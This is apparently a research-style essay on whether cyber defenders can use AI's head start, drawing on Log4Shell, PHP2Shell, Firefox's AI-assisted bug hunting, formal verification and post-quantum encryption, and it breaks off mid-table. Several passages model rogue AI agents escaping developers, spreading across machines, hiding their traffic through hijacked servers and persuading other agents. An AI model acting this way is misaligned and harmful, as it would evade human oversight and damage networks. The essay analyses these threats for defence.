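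Clinton's estimate gives defenders 9 to 12 months from the April announcement before parity. AISI measured a shorter lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models, which would have put parity between August and November 2026. So far, events fit Clinton's dates better. In July, Kimi K3 was not far behind Mythos Preview on one simulated attack. But in October the best open-weight model still ranked just below GPT-5.5 in hacking, and GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

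Closed models caught up sooner. By October, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which went on to solve AISI's hardest simulated network. Its public version has safeguards, so most criminals can't use it that way. But those safeguards don't protect the rest of the world if the agent escapes from the developer, as OpenAI's agents did in July. By the time of that escape, Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for about four months, and the organizations that joined in June had been using it for about five weeks at most.

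The 18 months are harder to check, because Clinton's estimate also depends on defenders. The period should end when they have fixed enough flaws and installed enough patches that the new models find little left to exploit. At the pace they had kept since May, open-source maintainers would need more than three years just to patch the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, which could speed up repairs and reduce the number of new flaws. Unless the volunteers who maintain open-source software get similar help, 18 months looks too short.

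## Log4Shell and how much of the attack surface must be secured

Anthropic's dashboard does not track how long users take to install patches, but an older flaw gives a rough idea. In December 2021, the public learned of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j. Log4j is a free, volunteer-maintained tool that Java programs use to keep records of what they do, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages.

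A program that uses Log4j might record the name a visitor types on a login page. In the affected versions, an attacker could type a specially written instruction instead of a name, and Log4j would fetch code from a server the attacker chose and run it. The attack was easy and required no password or mistake by an employee. The US government's vulnerability database gave the flaw a severity score of 10, the highest possible.

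### From report to attack

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) covers the first investigation by a body the US government set up to study major cyber incidents. It found that the flaw was more than eight years old when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it on November 24, 2021. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j, had added a fix to the code by December 5. On December 9, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. Apache released the patch the next day, 16 days after the engineer's report.

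Attackers were faster. One technology company saw a spike in automated scans for vulnerable computers less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Security researchers caused some of this traffic, but another company, Akamai, attributed about 57 percent of the first week's activity to known malicious actors.

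The patch may have revealed the flaw. Apache's volunteers work in public, and the WeChat post analyzed a test version of the patch that they had already put online. The board considered this explanation reasonable but could not confirm it. Anyone can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed, and AI makes the comparison easier. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, relay a Google report that hackers now use AI to work backward from patches to the flaws they fix. Once a patch is released, defenders may therefore have to install it before attackers use it to find and exploit the flaw.

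In December 2021, many organizations first had to find out where they were using Log4j, because nobody had a list of the products that contained it. Researchers then found more flaws, and Apache released three further updates that month. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response, which is about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

Log4Shell did less damage than many experts had predicted. By July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. But it found that nobody collects reliable figures on Log4Shell attacks and that many organizations do not track them.

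### How many systems stayed exposed

Sonatype maintains the main public library of Java components, so it can see which versions of Log4j programmers download. In January 2022, nearly half of the downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. Sonatype's research that year put the share at 40 percent. Almost three years after the vulnerability was discovered, the share was 13 percent, according to SC Magazine UK's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*.

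The share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable then stopped falling. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) counts 299,643,258 downloads that year, of which about 13 percent, or nearly 40 million, contained Log4Shell. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* notes that safe versions had been available for almost four years by then.

Download counts don't measure how many systems have an old version installed, because an automated process can download the same file thousands of times, while a forgotten server that still runs a version from 2020 downloads nothing. A count of applications gives a much lower figure for Log4Shell itself. A December 2023 report by the software-testing company Veracode, described in ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, covered more than 38,000 applications at nearly 3,900 organizations. It found that 2.8 percent had a version with Log4Shell. Another 3.8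 percent had a version with a later serious flaw, and 32 percent still used the first generation of Log4j, which has several flaws of its own and has had no support since 2015.

By this count, coverage two years after the patch was about 97 percent against Log4Shell but at best 61 percent against all known flaws in Log4j. The second figure applies to an attacker who can use whichever flaw is available.

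Many users could not act until their suppliers did. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* examined a US government list of 2,100 software vendors and found that about a third had fixed the flaw. For more than half, nobody knew whether they had fixed it or even whether it affected them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer", which would mean until 2032 or later. The plateau at 13 percent fits that forecast. A lead of four to seven months, the range AISI measured for hacking ability, would have run out between April and July 2022 if it had begun when the patch was released.

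### Organizations that patch late

For many organizations, it may hardly matter whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Even if AI gives defenders excellent tools, these organizations will be slow to buy and use them. A UK government survey cited in the paper found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Some small firms without an update policy may have computers that update automatically, but these figures are low for such basic precautions.

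The neglect can be a sensible business decision. Until recently, a break-in took skilled people at almost every step, and there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, so a small manufacturer could reasonably expect attackers to ignore it. If thieves stole its customers' data, the customers would bear much of the cost. Companies therefore tend to spend heavily on security only after they have been breached.

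AI weakens this protection by making each attack cheaper, so more companies become worth attacking. The same protection may also explain part of the mild outcome in 2021, when human attackers could follow up on only some of the systems they could enter. A rogue agent might not need a profit, because a dentist's server with nothing worth stealing could still help it hide where its traffic comes from.

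Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organizations to invest more, but probably only after they have suffered substantial damage. A head start does little to help an organization that waits for the first attacks, because the head start has ended by then. Governments can sometimes make organizations act sooner. In December 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with Log4Shell, but it could not order private companies to do the same.

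### Equipment that cannot be updated

Some owners could not patch even if they wanted to. PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, shows how common this is. PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, and the security company Calif found a way to exploit the flaws this year. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in the discovery.

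PHP's maintainers released a fix on October 21, 2026, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that version 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. The day before the release, the internet-scanning company Modat counted 4.4 million PHP services reachable from the internet. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that about 79 percent of those with a known version ran one that the maintainers no longer supported. Website owners can usually move to a newer version, but may have to rewrite old code first.

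Physical devices can be much harder to secure. The security writer Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside twelve-year-old home routers, storage devices and office appliances. Their owners depend on the manufacturer for a patch, and have to replace the device if the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. The time needed to secure these devices then includes the years until their owners buy new ones.

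Isolating these devices is faster. Sanabria considers them low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them, and an owner can arrange that in an afternoon by changing the network's settings. But isolation offers little protection once an agent has entered the same network by another route.

### Outages from hurried patching

Installing patches faster can also cause damage. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a 2024 audit had already found one of the PHP flaws. Work on a fix stalled for months, partly because nobody knew how to exploit the flaw and partly because the engineers feared that a fix would break other software. When the patch came, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks also went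 offline.

A month later, on November 17, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went down. The agency said the outage happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked it directly to the PHP patches, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

It was one of several outages that month. Microsoft's email failed worldwide on November 11, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded US flights for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase and Apple then had problems too. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack. Only the National Security Agency's outage is clearly linked to urgent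 security patching, because Microsoft has not said what its fix was for. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment and neglected old systems, which probably explains most of the outages better than urgent patching does.

Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime. A hospital that tests a patch for two weeks is less likely to lose its records system to a bad patch, but attackers may start scanning for the unpatched flaw within hours. The hospital can reduce both risks by installing the patch on a few machines first and on the rest a day later. If it rushes and the patch takes down systems across the hospital, its managers will probably insist on longer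 tests next time.

### If any one breach is enough

Whether 97 percent coverage is good enough depends on what an attacker needs. Suppose that a break-in at any one of 1,000 targets would cause a catastrophe, and that each target independently has a 1 percent chance of being vulnerable. An agent that tries them all has about a 99.996 percent chance (1 − 0.99^1,000) of getting into at least one. To reduce that to 10 percent, defenders would have to cut each target's chance of being vulnerable to about 1 in 9,500.

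This model suits a threat such as an order for dangerous DNA, where one careless supplier among many can be enough. It is far too pessimistic about ordinary break-ins, which thousands of hospitals and firms have suffered with mostly local harm. Breaking into an open target is also only the first step if the agent still has to get past other defenses inside.

The targets also may not be independent, because many run the same software. In the extreme case, all 1,000 share a single program that has a 1 percent chance of an exploitable flaw. The chance of any breach is then only 1 percent, but a breach would expose every target at once. Log4Shell was closer to this case than to independence. Shared software makes a disaster less likely in any given month but much larger. It also allows one patch to protect every target, if their owners install it.

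Defenders can also reduce the number of targets. If only 10 sites could cause a catastrophe and each had the same 1 percent chance of being open, the chance that at least one was open would be a little under 10 percent. A power company removes a target when it disconnects a control room from the internet, even if the software inside is still flawed.

### If the agent has to spread

Now suppose that a single copy of the agent can do little harm, so it has to take over many machines. Let *r* be the number of new machines that each copy would take over in an unprotected world. (The small *r* keeps it apart from the required time *R*.) If defenders harden a share *c* of all machines, chosen at random, each copy takes over only *r*(1 − *c*) new ones on average. The spread dies out if that number is below 1, which requires:

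*c* > 1 − 1/*r*

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate what share of people to vaccinate. For *r* = 5, defenders have to harden more than 80 percent of machines, and for *r* = 50, more than 98 percent. If *r* = 5 and defenders harden 90 percent of machines, each copy produces half a new copy on average, so an outbreak that starts on one machine reaches about two in total. If they harden only 70 percent, each copy produces 1.5 new ones on average, and the tenth generation has about 58 copies.

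This target is much easier than fixing every vulnerability. If 87 percent of machines had been safe from Log4Shell, as the download figures loosely suggest, that would have stopped an agent with *r* = 5 that relied on this flaw alone, but not one with *r* = 50.

But a capable agent would know more than one flaw. Suppose it can use ten, and each is open on 2.8 percent of machines, as Veracode found for Log4Shell. If the flaws are spread independently, only about 75 percent of machines have none of the ten, which is below the threshold for *r* = 5. Imperfect hardening also raises the required coverage. If a hardened machine blocks nine attempts in ten, defenders need 89 percent coverage for *r* = 5. For *r* = 50, even complete coverage fails, because each copy would still compromise five more machines.

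The formula works best for simple malicious programs that try internet addresses at random. An intelligent agent could scan for open machines before attacking and skip the hardened ones, since scanning takes little effort. Hardening would then slow the agent, but the spread would end only when it ran out of open machines. If 98 percent of ten million machines were hardened, 200,000 would still be open. These may also be concentrated in the same industries and networks, where the agent could spread quickly even if average coverage is high.

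Other features of the real world help defenders. An agent that runs on a model as large as Kimi K3 would need data centers, which are few enough to protect individually, though it could still use ordinary machines to store files or relay messages. Defenders can also find and delete copies before they spread, which lowers *r* without any hardening.

### Protecting the most important targets first

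Both models assume that every target is equally important, but some matter far more. If *r* = 5 and half of the spread goes through a hundred large hosting companies, securing those companies first lowers *r* to 2.5 and reduces the coverage needed among all other machines from 80 to 60 percent. Securing a hundred companies that have full-time security teams could take only weeks.

PHP's maintainers tried something similar in the months before October 21. They privately gave the fix to the companies that host the most websites, so that much of the web would be safe before attackers could study the patch. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that the secret largely held and that the expected mass break-ins did not happen. Apache had ruled out a period of secrecy for Log4j because Log4j had too many users.

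The PHP effort was still partly lucky. Attackers first tried to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the public patch, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials reported no successful ones, according to Constantin. The flaws were unusually hard to exploit. If they had been as easy to exploit as Log4Shell, four days might have been enough for a disaster.

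*Differential access* applies the same idea to AI models. A developer gives defenders a capability before potential attackers can get it, or gives defenders a stronger version. Project Glasswing is an example. To decide who gets access, the developer considers how dangerous the model is, how many others depend on a given defender, and whether that defender can use the model safely. Everyone can have a low-risk tool, while a riskier one might go only to vetted researchers and major software suppliers. A government could keep the most dangerous model to itself and use it to test other organizations' defenses for them.

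That last option might suit a town's water utility, which is critical but has no one who could operate a hacking model. Early access to such a model would do little for the utility, but a visiting team that found and closed an open remote login would help the same day. Some of the most important targets are trailing-edge organizations, so protecting them first can mean doing the work for them.

Defenders can also prioritize the wrong targets. Before December 2021, few people would have put a logging tool maintained by volunteers high on a list of critical targets. An agent that finds the important targets secured can also turn to the neglected ones, so leaving those unsecured is acceptable only if attacks on them cannot lead to a catastrophe.

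### When both sides invest more

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the offense-defense balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to Murphy and Stone's summary, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who looks hard enough can in principle find them all.

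A small example shows the turning point. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides find the same share of them independently, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If AI raises both sides from 10 to 50 percent, security gets worse even though neither side has gained on the other. Security becomes much better than it was at the start if AI raises both to 99 percent. Giving defenders better tools could therefore be the right strategy even if the results are disappointing for a while.

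The gain at the high end depends on defenders keeping up. If AI raises the attacker's share from 10 to 90 percent while a trailing-edge organization stays at 10 percent, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 81. Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and thousands of those reported by Anthropic's models are unpatched. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still worse at fixing bugs than at exploiting them.

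Real programs also change, and every update can add flaws that neither side has looked for yet. Even in the table's last row, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of having at least one usable flaw. That may be tolerable on an office computer, but if one breach of a system is enough to cause a catastrophe, defenders would need something closer to certainty, such as a machine-checked proof that a whole class of flaws is absent.

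## Machine-checked software and whether hardening can be finished

Defenders would need proofs less if they could find and fix every flaw by ordinary means, and some programmers think they soon can. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities its developers had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which announced the fixes, concludes that "the defects are finite" and that developers can finally find them all.

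If a program's usable flaws can all be found and fixed, defenders could finish hardening it, given a long enough head start. The opposing view is that new code will keep adding flaws and stronger attackers will keep finding ones they can use. Defenders would then have to keep fixing flaws for as long as anyone used the software, and no head start would be long enough to finish.

### Do flaws run out?

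Mozilla's argument starts with why attackers used to have the advantage. Developers searched for flaws largely by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Few people had the skill to read the code and find the flaws that fuzzing missed. An attacker could spend months looking for a single flaw this way, while the defender had to find them all.

Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview can find every kind of vulnerability that people can, which makes finding them cheap for defenders too. It hasn't seen the model find a flaw that a top human researcher could not have found, which suggests that there is a limit to the kinds of flaws models can find. Mozilla doesn't expect later models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has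 Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided that patches reach users quickly.

Christoph Landolt, a doctoral researcher at the German cybersecurity center CISPA, is less hopeful. idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026) describes a game-theory model by Landolt and colleagues in which releasing a patch and withholding it both do more harm than good once attackers can find new flaws faster than users install updates. Landolt also cites a tracking website's estimate that the time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

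Attackers may not need to wait for the disclosure. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, working from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. A reader commenting on that post asks how long a project that dropped everything except security fixes would take to reach the point where AI models no longer found flaws faster than the team could fix them. An answer of one to three years would call for a very different response from "never". Firefox is one of the few projects with enough public data to start answering this question.

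### What happened to Firefox

In 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the developers used the model to find and fix flaws in Firefox. They ran many searches at once, each in one file, and had the model build a test that triggered each suspected flaw, which weeded out false alarms. People then removed duplicates, wrote and reviewed the fixes, and managed the releases. More than 100 people contributed code.

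Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, an isolated process with few privileges, and an attacker typically needs another flaw to get out.

One of the flaws that Mozilla fixed that spring had been in the code for 15 years, and another for 20. This favors the finite-stock view, because nobody can add more 20-year-old flaws, so a thorough search should eventually find them all. But the developers wrote in May that they had not yet done so, and later releases support this. In July, Mozilla (2026) disclosed more high-severity flaws, including ways out of the sandbox. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), from October 13, credits one OpenAI researcher with finding at least six high-severity flaws, so outsiders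 could still find serious problems after Mozilla had searched for months. Two weeks later, Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them of high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026).

These totals are hard to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla used to bundle bugs found by its own staff. One entry for Firefox 150 covered 154 of them. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain that each memory bug found by staff now gets its own entry. They also warn that the number of entries is not a reliable measure of security.

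The April total of 423 counts individual bugs, so a rough comparison is still possible. Firefox now has a new release every two weeks, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). If every release fixed as many flaws as Firefox 159, the monthly total would be about 360. One release may not be typical, but there is no sign yet that the flaws are running out.

That doesn't mean Mozilla is falling behind, because the number of fixes measures how fast it removes flaws, not how many are left. Newer models may find subtler flaws, and the developers may have searched more of the code since April. The age of each flaw would be more informative. If old flaws are running out, a growing share of the flaws Mozilla finds should be in recent code. Its public advisories list who reported each flaw and how serious it is, but not when it was introduced.

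The evidence on zero-days is more encouraging. Mozilla reserves its highest rating, "critical", for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to use. None of the 271 flaws in April or the 167 in October had that rating, so as far as anyone knows, defenders found them before attackers did.

### A stock-and-flow model

A simple model shows why faster repair may not end the problem. Each month, defenders remove a share *p* of the flaws in a program, and programmers then add *n* new ones. If there were *S* flaws last month, there are now:

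(1 − *p*) × *S* + *n*

The number of flaws stops changing when defenders remove as many each month as are added. This happens at *n*/*p* flaws, where *n* is the number of new flaws each month and *p* is the share of existing flaws removed each month. With 100 new flaws a month and 10 percent of existing flaws removed, the number settles at 1,000. With 50 percent removed, it settles at 200. Even if defenders removed every existing flaw each month, the 100 newest would still be there.

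The table shows what happens to a program that starts with 5,000 flaws:

| New flaws per month | Share removed per month | Flaws after one year | Flaws in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2,130 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 201 | 200 |
| 10 | 50% | 21 | 20 |
| 0 | 10% | 1,412 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The number of flaws can reach zero only if no new ones are added, and the speed of repair then determines how long that takes. Starting from 1,000 flaws, defenders who remove 10 percent of those remaining each month need about five and a half years to bring the average number left below one, or ten months if they remove 50 percent.

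The benefit of a fast search also lasts only as long as the search does. If a team that removes 50 percent a month goes back to removing 10 percent, the stock climbs from 200 to about 770 within a year. Defenders who use a head start for a single large clean-up would lose most of the gain in the same way.

AI can raise both the inflow of flaws and the rate at which they are removed. Suppose AI-written code doubles the inflow to 200 a month while AI search doubles the removal rate from 10 to 20 percent. The program still ends up with 1,000 flaws. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI could also make programs too complicated for people to understand, so that flaws get harder to find as quickly as the search for them improves.

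Checking code before release reduces the inflow of new flaws. In May, Mozilla was planning to have models scan each change as programmers submit it. If such a check caught 90 percent of new flaws, 10 a month would get through, as in the third row of the table.

Stronger attackers complicate the model, because the stock that matters is the number of flaws an attacker can find. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, while one with Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Most of the flaws Mythos Preview found were presumably already in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it. The stock of findable flaws can therefore jump when a better model appears, even if nobody has written new code. If Mozilla is right about the ceiling, these jumps will eventually stop, but the evidence for a ceiling is limited to what one generation of models has found so far.

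### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

*Formal verification* can stop the inflow of a chosen kind of flaw. It means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Fuzzing might try a billion files on an image viewer without a crash, and the next file could still crash it. A proof covers every possible file at once. It works like this:

1. Someone writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do or must never do. For the image viewer, it might state that the program never writes outside the memory set aside for the picture.
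2. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input.
3. A small program called a proof checker tests each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

The checker makes this work unusually suitable for AI. The computer scientist Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

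Without AI, formal verification was extremely slow. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about two lines of code per person per working day. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early test of AI help, reports that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

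In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that formal verification no longer requires years of expert effort. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for fuzzing open-source software.

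The project reused these libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass an input to part of a library. Software converted the tests into specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input could make them fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files.

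The guarantee has exact limits, most of which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

- **Programs:** 239 test programs, each of which runs part of one of the 123 libraries and does one thing at a time.
- **Inputs:** every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
- **Code:** the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so the proof also catches errors that appear when a compiler translates the source code.
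- **Environment:** a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.
- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have built into the code).

The proofs do not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach. They also don't apply directly to the copies on most phones and laptops, whose processors run different instructions, although the bug fixes should help there too. And a library can meet the specification while giving wrong answers, as long as it doesn't crash.

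The proof for seL4 is much stronger in this respect because it shows that the system does what its specification requires. The October project therefore did not do the equivalent of the seL4 work 123 times. One of its results did come closer to that standard, by proving that the zlib compression code in Linux follows its published specification.

Even the weaker property is valuable, since memory errors are among the most common ways attackers break into computers. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate such proofs, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next vulnerability. Galois sells this kind of work, but the October results make its argument more plausible than it was a year ago.

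Program size may still be an obstacle. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines safer candidates for verification, and suggests other measures for larger programs and for cases where defenders need results sooner. A browser is far larger. A verified version also protects only the people who install it, so the delays that followed Log4Shell would apply here too.

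### Rewriting old code

Another way to stop memory errors is to write programs in a language that doesn't allow them. In C and C++, a program can keep using a piece of memory after giving it up (a *use-after-free* error), and an attacker may be able to fill that memory with something harmful. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause this error.

Rewriting existing code in a memory-safe language is slow. Mozilla added the first Rust component to Firefox in 2016, and ten years later it wrote that it still could not stop everything and rewrite decades of C++. At least ten of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox 158 involved use-after-free errors. AI may speed up the translation, but at the pace so far, a complete rewrite would take far longer than any measured lead time.

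Writing new code in Rust and leaving the old code alone takes less work. This immediately reduces the number of new memory errors, and AI can search the old code for existing ones. Rust won't stop other kinds of flaws. Firefox 158 also fixed at least two errors in the part of the browser that translates website scripts into machine code. Rust cannot prevent these because it checks the translator's code but not the machine code it produces.

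### What a proof leaves open

Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Log4j logging library, shows that a program can be free of memory errors and still be dangerous. Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language, and the attack used a feature that its developers had added on purpose. A proof that Log4j never crashed would not have ruled out the attack. Checking the library against a specification that forbade running outside code would have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to think of including that rule.

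Proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware. In 2018, researchers showed that many common processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, even when the software was correct. Programmers can work around some hardware flaws, but owners may have to wait for new chips to fix the rest. A proof may also assume that an encryption method is secure, and mathematicians can later find weaknesses in that method.

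Other attacks don't need a flaw in the program. An administrator can put a correct database on the internet without a password. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in partly by using credentials that users had exposed, and a server that works as specified will accept a valid credential from anyone. An employee who believes a forged message from the boss may let the attacker in.

AI agents can be deceived too. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when companies let agents talk to one another, a compromised agent can try to persuade the others in ordinary language. Dividing the network into sections may not contain that agent, and it also achieves little if all the sections accept the same credentials, because an attacker can then enter each one separately.

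### Removing an attack or outpacing it

Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, also model how attackers and defenders develop together. They distinguish removing a dangerous possibility altogether from making it harder to use. Let *K* be the attacker's capability and *H* the amount of hardening. If each unit of hardening halves the risk, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is proportional to:

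*K* / 2^*H*

Each time the attacker's capability doubles, defenders need another unit of hardening to keep the risk the same. Detection is more demanding because its capacity has to grow in proportion to the attacker's capability. If defenders make the attack impossible, the risk is zero however capable the attacker becomes, and they only have to do this once.

For example, if attackers' capability doubled every 4.7 months, as the length of hacking tasks does in AISI's estimate, then after eighteen months defenders would need almost four more units of hardening and about fourteen times as much detection. An attack defenders had removed at the start would need no further work.

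In the model, attackers also reduce hardening by opening new routes. Suppose defenders add 2 units of hardening a month and each unit of attacker capability, *K*, destroys 0.1 units a month. Hardening then grows while *K* is below 20 and shrinks when *K* is above 20, even if defenders work just as hard. Either defenders remove opportunities fast enough that the attacker's capability declines, or the hardening runs out and the risk keeps growing. The outcome depends partly on where each side starts, so a head start can make a lasting difference even though the work never ends.

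This last result depends on attackers improving more slowly when they have fewer targets. That may be true of criminals, but it is doubtful for rogue agents, because AI companies will improve their models no matter how many targets are left. Nagaraj and Lee also stress that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has estimated the real ones. The distinction between removal and hardening doesn't depend on those numbers.

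Firefox provides a small real example. Human researchers had escaped its sandbox several times by altering *prototypes*, shared templates from which objects in the browser's privileged code inherit their behavior. Mozilla responded by freezing the templates by default instead of fixing each case separately. When the developers later read the logs of their AI search, they saw that the model had tried this route many times and that the freeze had stopped it each time.

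By contrast, the AI search did get around a wrapper that Firefox puts around code from outside libraries, because the checks on data coming out had a gap. The wrapper makes attacks harder but has to leave a channel open so the browser can get its data back.

Blocking a type of attack in shared software can also avoid much of the delay in deploying defenses. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a harmful script to run inside someone else's web page. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes work on a browser feature that would prevent an entire class of these attacks without changes to a website's code. Browsers usually update themselves, so the feature could protect even neglected sites.

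Removing a dangerous feature works only as long as nobody puts it back or adds another that does the same thing. Attackers will also look for other routes, so the program as a whole can still need work even if each removal is permanent.

### Which work has an end

Defenders can finish a job when what they are securing does not change. They can delete a feature such as the one behind Log4Shell, take a control room off the internet, or prove a property of a small program that rarely changes. It makes sense to ask whether these jobs can be finished within the head start. Stronger attackers do not undo the result unless one of its assumptions fails.

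Software that keeps changing needs a new proof for every version, so the work never ends. The amount of work depends on how often programmers change the code, not on how capable attackers become. If AI can produce the proofs automatically, developers could refuse to release any version that lacks one, which would keep new flaws of the kind the proofs rule out from entering released software.

Defenders can never finish searching unproved code for flaws, watching for intruders, replacing stolen passwords, checking configurations or training staff, and much of this work gets harder as attackers improve. A head start helps with this work only if defenders can keep up the pace afterward. When time is short, they should therefore start by removing whatever opens the most dangerous routes of attack, because those removals will still work when attackers catch up.

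## Replacing the world's encryption

Even a machine-checked proof may assume that an encryption method is secure. Governments and companies are now replacing some of the most widely used methods. This replacement is a good example of how long a worldwide defense takes, since it has a known start, public deadlines and published adoption figures. It also doesn't depend on new AI, so defenders could start years before the threat arrived.

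The encryption being replaced is *public-key cryptography*, which does two jobs. Key agreement lets two computers that have never been in contact settle on a secret key even while someone is listening. Digital signatures prove a computer's identity or show that a software update comes from its maker. Online banking and private messaging depend on both. Most systems use RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that nobody is publicly known to have solved efficiently on an ordinary computer, but that a large quantum computer could solve. *Post-quantum* algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on other problems, which researchers believe neither kind of computer could solve efficiently. The two main ones are ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures. The ciphers that scramble the data once both sides have a key can mostly stay.

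### Ten years in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Some companies started before the standards were final. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and in 2022 turned on post-quantum key agreement for all the websites it serves, according to its April roadmap (Cloudflare, 2026).

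These were the main US deadlines before December 2026:

| Deadline | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Suppliers of new equipment for national security systems |
| 2029 | Google and Cloudflare, by their own choice |
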